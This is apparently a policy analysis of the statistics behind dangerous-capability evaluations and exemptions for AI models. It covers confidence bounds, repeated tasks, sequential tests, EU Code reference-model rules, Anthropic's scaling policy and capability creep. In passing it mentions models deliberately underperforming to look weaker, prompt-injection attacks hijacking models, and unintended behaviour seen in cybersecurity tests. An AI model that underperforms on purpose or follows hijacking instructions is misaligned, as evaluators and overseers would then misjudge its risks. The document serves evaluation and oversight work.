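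### One success or more

The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to tests with some successes. Its upper bound is the highest success rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would still occur at least 5 percent of the time. For one success in 20 attempts, the bound solves

```
(1 − p)^20 + 20 × p × (1 − p)^19 = 0.05,   which gives p = 21.6%
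```

The first term is the chance of no successes, and the second is the chance of exactly one. One success raises the bound from 14 to 22 percent, and a second raises it to 28 percent.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using AI models as graders, contains a short proof that the method's bound falls below the true rate in at most 5 percent of tests, whatever the true rate is. For the bound to be that low, the test must have produced one of the lowest possible counts, which together have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring at the true rate. The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or require a minimum sample size, so the method suits small tests.

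The bound on the model's success rate is useful when the hazard threshold is also a rate, such as succeeding at a laboratory protocol more than a quarter of the time. If the task is a complete attack, a single success would show that the model can carry one out, so a bound of 22 percent does not justify exempting it.

### Repeating the same tasks

Both formulas assume independent attempts, but evaluators often have only a few tasks and repeat each of them. A model that fails a task because it lacks a piece of knowledge will probably fail it again, so the second failure adds little evidence. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at the same task have the same outcome.

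Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by a "design effect". Take 300 failures, made up of 30 tasks with ten attempts each, and a correlation of 0.5:

```
design effect          =  1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5   =  5.5
effective sample size  =  300 / 5.5            =  about 55
upper bound            =  1 − 0.05^(1/55)      =  5.3%
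```

The 300 attempts are worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Kaur warns that this is only a rough figure, because the effective sample size is not a real count of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and lets those rates vary from task to task. At a correlation of 0.5 and an average success rate of p, the chance of ten failures on one task is

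```
(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × ... × (1 − p/10)
```

If p were 3.4 percent, all 30 tasks would come out clean 5 percent of the time, so 3.4 percent is the upper bound under this statistical model. In the worst case, repeats add no information, which leaves only 30 trials and a bound of 9.5 percent. The choice of statistical model matters, but every figure is at least three times the 1 percent that a developer would get by treating repeats as independent.

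A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had AI agents attempt the same questions up to 64 times each. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools, they found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. With the rough formula, those values put the bound in the example between 3.7 and 7.6 percent. The lowest correlation came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it was right only 6.6 percent of the time, so correlations may be lower for models that nearly always fail. A developer whose results are all clean can't check this, because estimating the correlation requires results that vary. The developer has to use a value measured on a stronger model on the same tasks or assume a high one.

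For a fixed number of attempts, Mustahsan and colleagues advise using as many different tasks as possible. Three hundred independent tasks with one attempt each would restore the 1 percent bound. The advice is sound but hard to follow in weapons biology or cybersecurity, where specialists have to write each new task, while repeating a task takes only computing time. The paper counted a timeout or a technical error as a wrong answer, which is fair to someone choosing a product but less suitable for an exemption. In a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, this rule would add failures in which the model never had a proper chance and lower the bound without good reason.

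The correction applies only to conclusions about tasks beyond the test. The 300 failures do show that the model's average success rate on those 30 tasks is below 1 percent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and calculates wider intervals for the second. An exemption always depends on accuracy on the wider population, because attackers do not limit themselves to the test questions.

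### Choosing a limit and a stopping point

To make a decision, the developer compares the bound with a limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this comparison as a one-sided hypothesis test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The tester chooses an unacceptable success rate, p₀, and assumes that the model has it. The p-value is the chance that a model with that rate would do as badly as this one did, or worse. If the p-value is at most 5 percent, the tester concludes that the true rate is below p₀. This is equivalent to checking that the Clopper–Pearson bound is no higher than p₀.

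Evaluators can calculate in advance how many attempts they need to support a claim about a model. Even if every attempt fails, it takes 29 attempts to show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 10 percent, 59 for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones that reported no dangerous capability were underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to have a good chance of establishing what the accompanying policy claims implied. The models may still have lacked the capability, but the evaluations were not strong evidence of it.

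Allowing no successes keeps a test short but can fail models that may be acceptable. A model with a 1 percent success rate, for example, has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts and so losing its exemption. To cut that chance to 5 percent while still catching 95 percent of models with a 5 percent success rate, a fixed-size test needs 181 attempts and must allow up to four successes.

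A sequential test needs fewer on average, because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. The tester can't get the same saving by recalculating the ordinary bound after every attempt and stopping once it is low enough, since each look is another chance to be misled by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead use the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score. With 5 percent as the hazardous rate and 1 percent as the acceptable one, it works as follows:

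```
each failure adds          ln(0.99 / 0.95)  =  +0.041
each success adds          ln(0.01 / 0.05)  =  −1.61
conclude "below limit" at  ln(0.95 / 0.05)  =  +2.94
stop without exemption at                      −2.94
```

This test ends after 72 attempts if the model fails every one, and each success raises the number of failures required by about 39. If the model's true success rate is 1 percent, the test takes about 107 attempts on average instead of 181. That saves about 40 percent, in line with the saving of up to 40 percent that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for models that truly lack the capability.

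*CELEUS* (2026), a method for making evaluations cheaper, uses a more flexible tool called the e-process. In its simplest form, the tester starts with 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each failure and by 0.01/0.05 after each success. If the true rate is 5 percent or more, the product has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test goes on. The tester can therefore stop when money runs out, or continue when more arrives, without invalidating the result. A clean run reaches 20 after 73 attempts, so this flexibility requires only one extra attempt in the example.

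*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from AISI that ends an evaluation once its estimate of the score is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57 to 97 percent with almost no change in the scores. When a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, the tool treats the uncertainty as five times larger than it is, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success can appear. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5 percent, so none of them triggered this safeguard, and the results give little evidence of how many attempts the tool would save in tests meant to show that a capability is absent. The tool can also stop when further attempts barely improve precision. That is sensible for estimating an average score, but an exemption still requires the bound to be below the limit.

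### Several capabilities at once

An evaluation usually covers several capabilities, and each bound has its own chance of being too low. With five independent tests at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 23 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the five is allowed a 1 percent chance of error instead of 5 percent. Twenty clean attempts then give a bound of 21 percent for each capability instead of 14 percent, and a 1 percent bound requires 459 clean attempts instead of 299. The number required rises slowly after that, to 528 per capability for ten capabilities.

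Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction from Simes' test. The tester sorts the five p-values and compares the smallest with 1 percent, the next with 2 percent, and so on up to 5 percent for the largest. If any p-value is under its limit, the tester can conclude that at least one of the five capabilities is below its hazardous rate. To say which ones, the tester needs an extension such as Hochberg's method.

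A developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if a model is exempt only when it passes all five. A false exemption then requires the model to exceed the limit in some capability and still pass the test for it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time whatever the other tests show. The correction matters for partial exemptions, because each test is then a separate chance of a false exemption. For example, a model that passes in biology but fails in cybersecurity would skip only the full biology evaluation. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes an alternative, fixed-sequence testing, for a different problem. The tester sets the order in advance, runs each test at the full 5 percent level and stops at the first failure. The model keeps any exemptions it earned before then, but an early failure prevents any later exemption.

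### How far a clean result should change a belief

A 95 percent bound does not make it 95 percent probable that a particular model is below it, because that also depends on how likely a hazard seemed before the test. Kaur deals with this by comparing two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output: an elevated rate p, and an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

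```
likelihood ratio  =  [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n
```

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the elevated rate is 1 percent, the ratio for a clean result is 0.07, and someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give elevated risk a probability of 7 percent. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, so if the elevated rate is 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 percent.

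This leads to a rate below which no practical benchmark helps. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. The elevated rate must then be at least

```
ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5)  =  1.4 in 100,000
```

For a rarer harm, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds. The exact boundary depends on the reduction in odds required and the rate used for comparison. Halving the odds is a weak standard for declaring anything safe, and requiring a hundredfold reduction would raise the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. Comparing the elevated rate with zero instead of with half its value would lower the original boundary to 0.7 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any weapons risk is below the boundary, since nobody has good figures for how common such outputs are.

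How much a clean result must reduce the odds of a hazard should depend on the stakes. In Kaur's formula, the likelihood ratio can be no more than 1/(L × O), where L is the loss from releasing a hazardous model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O is the odds of a hazard before the test. If L is 100 and the odds are even, a clean result must reduce the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at an elevated rate of 1 percent. If a low general score has already reduced the odds to 1 to 20, the test only has to reduce them by a factor of 5, which takes 320 prompts. At odds of 1 to 100, the formula requires no test.

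That last case describes an exemption threshold mathematically. Without a test, the decision to exempt a model depends entirely on the starting odds, which are very sensitive to assumptions. In the earlier example of a weak model, lowering the correlation between general ability and hazardous skill from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the chance of a hazard 200-fold.

Adding more prompts is also an inefficient way to strengthen a clean result. A better way is to use a test that draws harmful output from nearly all hazardous models and very few safe ones. Kaur imagines an expert campaign of attacks that would succeed on 90 percent of hazardous models and 10 percent of safe ones. One clean campaign would divide the odds that a model is hazardous by nine (0.9/0.1), about as much as 4,400 clean fixed prompts would if hazardous models produced harmful output at an elevated rate of 0.1 percent. A high success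 rate for the attacks doesn't prove that the test is good, because the attacks may also succeed on safe models. If the campaign worked on 85 percent of safe models, five clean campaigns would lower the odds less than that single one.

Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert bases each prompt on the answers to earlier ones. To learn how often a campaign exposes a hazardous model, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

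Zero Energy shows how much a positive control adds. Before any model had broken into the network, a failure might only have meant that the task was impossible. GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, which puts its true success rate above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence. A model with a 78 percent success rate would fail three times in a row only about 1 percent of the time. Three failures by another model would therefore be strong evidence that it is less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, provided that it was really trying, but its true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

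### Fixing the acceptable rate first

None of these formulas determines what success rate a regulator should accept. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose settling this before any testing. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range, and the system is certified only if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit. Levy and Perl model the procedure on aviation because manufacturers there already have to show that they meet such a limit.

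Setting a public limit before testing is the paper's main contribution to the question of exemptions. It prevents a developer from choosing its cutoff after seeing the scores, which Microsoft's framework would allow. It also makes someone answerable for the choice, which Levy and Perl regard as a value judgment that engineers shouldn't make alone.

Their statistical tools are less suitable. One assumes that certain confidence scores inside the system's output follow a bell curve, which is often untrue of language models when the inputs contain random typing errors. In one exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but the formal guarantee no longer held. The tools also cover only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks, so they can't be used for most questions about misuse.

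The final step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is very conservative. For 299 clean attempts, it gives a bound of 7 percent, while the exact formula gives 1 percent. Reaching 1 percent with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 15,000 attempts, and meeting aviation's standard of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18. A regulator could keep the two stages but use Clopper–Pearson bounds in the second, or a beta-binomial model for repeated tasks.

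### Whether the tested tasks represent the real ones

These bounds apply to tasks like the ones in the test, and Kaur shows that they imply nothing about other tasks without a further assumption. Suppose a model is dangerous only on a certain kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test but nearly all of what real attackers ask. However large the test is, the result can be clean while the model helps almost every attacker. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about cybersecurity, where a score on a standard set of questions predicts the score on more questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from the set.

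The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that dangerous capability evaluations rely on proxy tasks. In biology this is unavoidable, because nobody can test directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers can check only whether the model helps with something safer, such as a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing evaluations of this kind provide only limited information about the real danger.

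A simulated attack is closer to reality but can still be easier or harder than a real one. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security. Both made the task easier, so a model that fails there would probably also fail against a similar network with a security team. But the network also had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems, which are common weaknesses in real organizations. A model's failure there is therefore poor evidence that a badly maintained hospital network would be safe from it.

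When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked. For an AI model, thoroughness depends partly on which kinds of task the testers left out. Suppose the tested tasks represent 90 percent of the ways to carry out some attack, and a clean result bounds the success rate on those at 1 percent. The success rate on the rest could be as high as 100 percent, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. A hundred times as many attempts at the tested tasks would reduce it only to 10.0 percent. Even that bound assumes attackers pick their methods at random, but they could use only the untested methods, for which the bound is 100 percent.

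## Exemption by comparison with a model already assessed

Testing every small model in a product line until the bounds are tight would be expensive. Developers therefore often compare a new model with a reference model, which they have already judged acceptable. If the reference model is at least as capable in every respect that matters for some harm, the new model should be acceptable too, and a full evaluation of it would be unnecessary. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used this reasoning for small models in 2026. It needs four premises:

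1. The reference model is acceptable, and would still be acceptable if someone assessed it today.
2. The new model is no better at any skill an attacker would need. Being worse on average is not enough.
3. Less ability means less danger. This is reasonable for help with weapons but not for a model's own conduct.
4. People can use the two models under similar conditions, including safeguards, tools and price.

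Price is easy to overlook in these comparisons, but a model that scores lower than the reference model can be more dangerous if it is cheaper to run. Suppose the reference model writes a working cyberattack in 5 percent of attempts, at $10 per attempt, and a small new model does so in 3 percent, at $1 per attempt. With $100, an attacker can make 10 attempts with the reference model or 100 with the small one. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the chance of getting a working attack is about 40 percent with the reference model and 95 percent with the small one.

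### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison a formal rule for models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Appendix 2 of the chapter defines a "safe reference model" and a "similarly safe or safer model". Both terms apply to one risk at a time, so a model can be similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

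A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. Another company's model qualifies if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
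3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The date in the first condition weakens the comparison. A model released in June 2025 that nobody has assessed under the Code can still serve as the reference for one released in 2027. The older model's developer only has to have no reason to think it unsafe, which is easier if the developer hasn't looked for risks.

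A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three further conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no way for the model to cause the harm that differs materially from those it foresaw for the reference model.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
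3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is higher.

The benchmark condition alone would exempt the cheap attack-writing model. The other two conditions could prevent the exemption, because the Code lists scalability among the sources of risk and a developer could reasonably foresee that a low price would allow more attempts. The outcome depends largely on how hard the developer looks for such differences.

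The developer must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information, but the Code gives no figure for it.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete all the work it skipped. During that time, a separate rule still requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or fix any model it knows to be unacceptable. Six months may not be enough if a developer has used one reference for ten models, since all ten would lose their exemptions at once.

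Judgments about a reference model can change. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning the risk of unintended behavior. In August, about a month after relying on this comparison, Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A low risk may still be acceptable, so Fable 5 would not necessarily have lost its status under the Code.

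### What the Code waives

| Duty | Usual rule | Rule for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless an early search finds none | Not required for that risk |
| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
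| Updated reports to the AI Office | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the model's report | Required where it is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

None of these waivers covers the developer's own evaluations. Samwald and colleagues refer to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that some internal work may also be reduced, but they don't say which parts. The clearest benefit to the developer is therefore less outside scrutiny. The developer must still send the AI Office a report that shows how the two models meet each condition and explains why no outside evaluator took part.

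Waiving outside evaluation makes most sense for a model far below any hazard threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes such evaluations as particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached a threshold. But a reference model under the Code can be past a hazard threshold and acceptable only because of its safeguards. A new model with the same abilities and safeguards could then skip outside evaluation, even though the Forum considers it particularly valuable for such models.

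Public reports of companies using the clause in 2026 are hard to find. This is weak evidence that nobody uses it, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the clause removes the duty to publish a summary. Developers have had wording to copy since METR (2025) gave the clause a section in a template for company safety frameworks.

The Code also contains a simpler exemption by comparison. It does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, even if that open model is unsafe. The reasoning seems to be that a thief would gain nothing by stealing a worse model than the one available for free. That is a fair argument about theft but would be a poor one for skipping capability tests, because two dangerous models with different strengths can do more harm than one.

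### Relative capability assessments

Outside the EU's rules, companies use a looser form of the same comparison. The Frontier Model Forum says that a relative capability assessment can usually show that a model behind the frontier has not reached a hazard threshold. The developer can show that the new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. The developer can also show that the new model is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, and give it similar safeguards.

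The argument from shared safeguards assumes that the safeguards work equally well on both models, but resistance to attack can differ greatly within one model family. On a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1 percent of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent of the time against Opus 5.5. The benchmark tests whether a model can be hijacked, not whether it will help with weapons, but the difference is a reason to test safeguards again on a smaller model.

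Developers compare the models using benchmarks of biology research, software engineering and general scientific knowledge. They can start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the first results are close to a level of concern. During training, they can also measure how well a model predicts the next word in scientific texts, which gives some indication of its capabilities before ordinary benchmarks become useful.

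A fair comparison requires the same prompting methods for both models, a check that neither model trained on the test questions, and models at comparable stages of development. The developer must also determine whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance. Suppose a new model can answer 70 percent of a set of questions but refuses one question in ten at random. It scores 63 percent and looks weaker than a reference model that can answer 64 percent and never refuses. Anyone who got around the refusals would have a model that scores 6 points higher than the reference model.

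Some new abilities do not show up in the scores. The Forum's example is a model with a new type of input or output that could help with laboratory work. Such a model may need a thorough assessment even if it scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. Conversely, a longer memory for text may be commercially valuable without giving an attacker anything new.

The Forum allows a new model to score somewhat higher than the reference if both are far from a hazard threshold, because even a large measurement error would not put the new model near it. Close to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability. The rule is sensible, but it requires the developer to estimate how far away the threshold is, which can't be done by comparing two models.

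The Forum also acknowledges that benchmarks are imperfect proxies for real harm. Cyber tests, for example, often use "capture the flag", in which the model must find hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Developers rarely check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and scores vary between runs. Companies also run the same benchmark in different ways, so a developer should test both models itself instead of taking the reference model's score from another company's report.

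Some of these problems matter less in a comparison than for an absolute score. If poor prompts lower both models' scores by 5 points, the difference between them is still right. But if the new model is better at using tools and the test provides none, the comparison will understate its ability relative to the reference model.

### Anthropic's rule and two smaller models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a preliminary assessment of each model, and a comprehensive one only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have been comprehensively assessed. A model met this standard if its gain on automated tests in dangerous fields was equivalent to four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

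Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and refined the rules on individual models in May (Anthropic, 2026). Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.

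The old rule determined which models Anthropic tested in depth, and the new one determines when it publishes an analysis. One advantage of the new rule is that weaker models also appear in the regular reports. But it gives no figure for "significantly", so outsiders can't check the decision as easily as they could check one based on a fourfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic's reduced testing of Haiku 5.5 is an example of this comparison. On four tests related to known weapons, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, but below Opus 5. For new biological weapons, Anthropic estimated that its abilities fell between those of the same two models. They were also well below those of three stronger models, none of which had reached the company's higher threshold.

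Anthropic gave little weight to the RNA questions on which Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because Haiku 5.5 struggled to design new sequences from its predictions. That is a good reason if people use Haiku 5.5 alone, but someone with access to several models could use Haiku 5.5 for the predictions and a stronger model for the design. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tests of single models can miss risks of this kind. Under the EU Code, the RNA result would break the rule that a model's scores must all be no higher than those of the model it is compared with, unless the developer could dismiss the difference as a minor gain.

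Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, was a closer case. It scored 167.93 on the company's capability index, compared with 169.12 for Opus 5.5, and was less capable on most but not all tests. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below the higher thresholds because Opus 5.5 was. The company's summary gives no margin of error for either index score, so a reader can't tell whether the 1.19-point gap could be due to chance.

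Anthropic could not rely only on its acceptance of Opus 5.5, because that model has broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research that could be used for harm. To justify the narrower safeguards on Sonnet 5.5, the company compared it with Opus 5, which has the same safeguards, and estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was similarly or less capable at developing new weapons. The decision therefore used Opus 5.5 as the reference for the capability threshold and Opus 5 as the reference for the safeguards.

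### How much better the new model could be

A lower score doesn't prove lower ability. Suppose a new model answers 62 percent of 200 questions correctly and the reference model answers 64 percent. If each model answered its own random set of questions, the calculation is

```
observed difference  =  62 − 64                                    =  −2.0 points
standard error       =  √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 200)   =   4.8 points
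95% upper bound      =  −2.0 + 1.645 × 4.8                         =  +5.9 points
```

The new model scored 2 points lower than the reference but could be about 6 points better. If the test had only 50 questions and the percentages were the same, the new model could be 14 points better.

Medical researchers address this problem with non-inferiority testing. To show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one, they choose in advance the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, and the drug passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. An exemption needs the reverse test, because the concern is that the new model is better. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gain, and the new model passes only if the upper bound on its gain is below that limit. With a limit of 3 points, the model in the example would need a full evaluation.

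A common mistake is to treat two models as equal because a test finds no statistically significant difference between them. This rewards developers for using poor tests, because a test with few questions rarely finds a significant difference. The Code's wording allows a similar mistake. If "within a negligible margin of error" means the statistical error of the test, a developer with a small test may disregard a large gain. The requirement for a wide safety margin supports a stricter reading, in which the upper bound on the new model's gain must be no higher than zero. On 200 questions, the new model would then have to score about 8 points below the reference. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the rule better.

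Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate sets one model may get more of the hard ones by luck. With shared questions, only those on which the models disagree affect the result. Suppose the 200 answers break down like this:

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 116 | 8 |
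| New model wrong | 12 | 64 |

The scores are still 62 and 64 percent, but the models disagree on only 20 questions.

```
standard error   =  √((8 + 12) / 200 − 0.02²) / √200   =   2.23 points
95% upper bound  =  −2.0 + 1.645 × 2.23                =  +1.7 points
```

The new model now passes under a 3-point limit. If the models disagreed on 40 questions, the bound would be 3.2 points and the new model would fail. Pairing probably helps most when a developer compares two of its own models, since models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

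Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. To give an equally able model an 80 percent chance of passing with a limit of 3 points, a developer would need about 3,200 questions if the two models answered separate sets, but about 690 if they answered the same questions and their results differed on one in ten.

Outsiders can do the paired calculation only if the developer publishes how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong. Companies often publish less. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included results from the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals. None fully described its elicitation methods, so a reader could not check whether two models had gone through the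 same procedure.

### Requiring every score to be lower

The Code requires the new model to score no higher on any of the relevant benchmarks. If it is exactly as able as the reference, it has about a 50 percent chance of scoring lower on each one. On five independent benchmarks, the chance of scoring lower on all of them is

```
0.5^5  =  3.1%
```

Ties raise the figure slightly. A strict version of the rule would require a full evaluation for about 97 percent of equally safe models. With 200 separate questions per benchmark, a model would have to score about 11 points lower than the reference on every benchmark to have a 95 percent chance of passing. Claude Sonnet 5 was probably an easy case, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model found it less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research. A model nearly as capable as its reference would be much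 less likely to pass.

Requiring a model to score lower than the reference on all five benchmarks protects strongly against exempting a model that is better at everything. A model that is 5 points better than the reference on every benchmark has a 15 percent chance of scoring lower on any given one, but only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of scoring lower on all five. The rule protects far less against a model that is 5 points better in one field and much worse in the other four. That model will almost certainly score lower on those four, so its chance of a false exemption is about 15 percent, the same as if the developer had run only the benchmark for its stronger field.

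A better rule limits the gain on each benchmark and tests both models on the same questions. With a limit of 3 points and 690 questions per benchmark, a new model that is only as able as the assessed one passes all five benchmarks about 33 percent of the time. With 1,250 questions per benchmark, it passes about 80 percent of the time. In either case, a model whose true gain exceeds the limit on even one benchmark has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing. Developers can afford this many multiple-choice questions, but not this many simulated cyberattacks at over $100 per run. For those, a developer would have to accept a wider limit or evaluate the model in full.

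### Creep

Disregarding small gains creates a further problem if an exempt model can serve as the reference for the next one. Suppose a fully evaluated model scores 60 percent on a biology test, models become hazardous at 70 percent, and the developer disregards gains of up to 2 points. The next release scores 62, the one after that 64, and the fifth scores 70. Each passed a comparison with its predecessor, but the fifth is hazardous and nobody has fully evaluated it. Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep. Each new drug is slightly worse than the last one approved, until the newest may be no better than a placebo.

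Capability can creep upward over successive exemptions even if no comparison deliberately allows an increase. If two models get the same total score on 200 shared questions but disagree on 20 of them, the new model could still be 3.7 points better. After five such comparisons in a row, each using new questions because the old benchmarks have become too easy, the last model could be 8.2 points better than the first. Testing the last model directly against the first would reduce the uncertainty to 3.7 points if they also disagreed on only 20 of 200 questions.

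The Code prevents creep only if a model that received an exemption cannot itself become a safe reference model. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires any reference model released after July 2025 to have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A developer could argue that an exempt model meets this requirement because it completed every step that applied to it and the AI Office received its report. If that argument were accepted, the chain in the example would be legal as long as each gain looked minor.

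The stronger reading is that an exempt model cannot serve as a reference. When a reference loses its status, the developer must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for the models that relied on it, which implies that those models had not already completed the full process. The Code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On this reading, every comparison is with a model that had the full assessment or was on the market before July 2025, so allowances cannot build up from one model to the next. But the Code does not say this directly, and a single sentence barring exempt models from serving as references would resolve the question.

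Even the stronger reading leaves a gap for a model that changes after release. Developers improve released models with new tools and further training, and several updates may each be too small to require a new report. For a developer's most capable models, the six-monthly report would normally cover the total change, but the Code waives that report for a model that is similarly safe for every identified risk. The AI Office could close this gap by applying the Code's definitions, under which a comparison concerns a single version of a model. Each updated version would then have to pass a new comparison with the original reference model.

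Anthropic's old rule dealt with creep more directly because it measured gains from the last comprehensively assessed model, however many releases came in between. Under the current policy, the baseline for an extra analysis includes any model whose risks the company has analyzed in a system card, so a series of small capability gains could avoid triggering that analysis. The regular risk reports limit this gap to about six months. Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline: when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

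## Deriving a threshold from a small set of tested models

A comparison with a reference model determines whether one new model is exempt. A regulator who wants a single exemption threshold for all developers has to set it before most of the models it will cover exist. The regulator has to base it on past models that have both a general capability score and a full evaluation result. There are few such models, and only a few of them are hazardous.

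The invented data set below lets us compare four ways of setting the threshold. It covers forty models, each with a score on a capability index and a full evaluation in one dangerous field.

```
10 hazardous:      142  143  147  149  150  151  152  153  155  158
30 not hazardous:  every even number from 92 to 150
```

The groups overlap, since five of the non-hazardous models score 142 or more.

### The lowest hazardous score

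The simplest rule exempts every model that scores below 142, the lowest score of any known hazardous model. It makes no mistakes on the past data. If the models are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they appeared carries no information, the next hazardous model is as likely as any of the first ten to score lowest of the eleven. It therefore has a 1 in 11 chance, or 9 percent, of falling below the threshold and being wrongly exempted. With k known hazardous models the chance is 1/(k + 1), so a 5 percent miss rate requires 19 of them. This calculation doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores.

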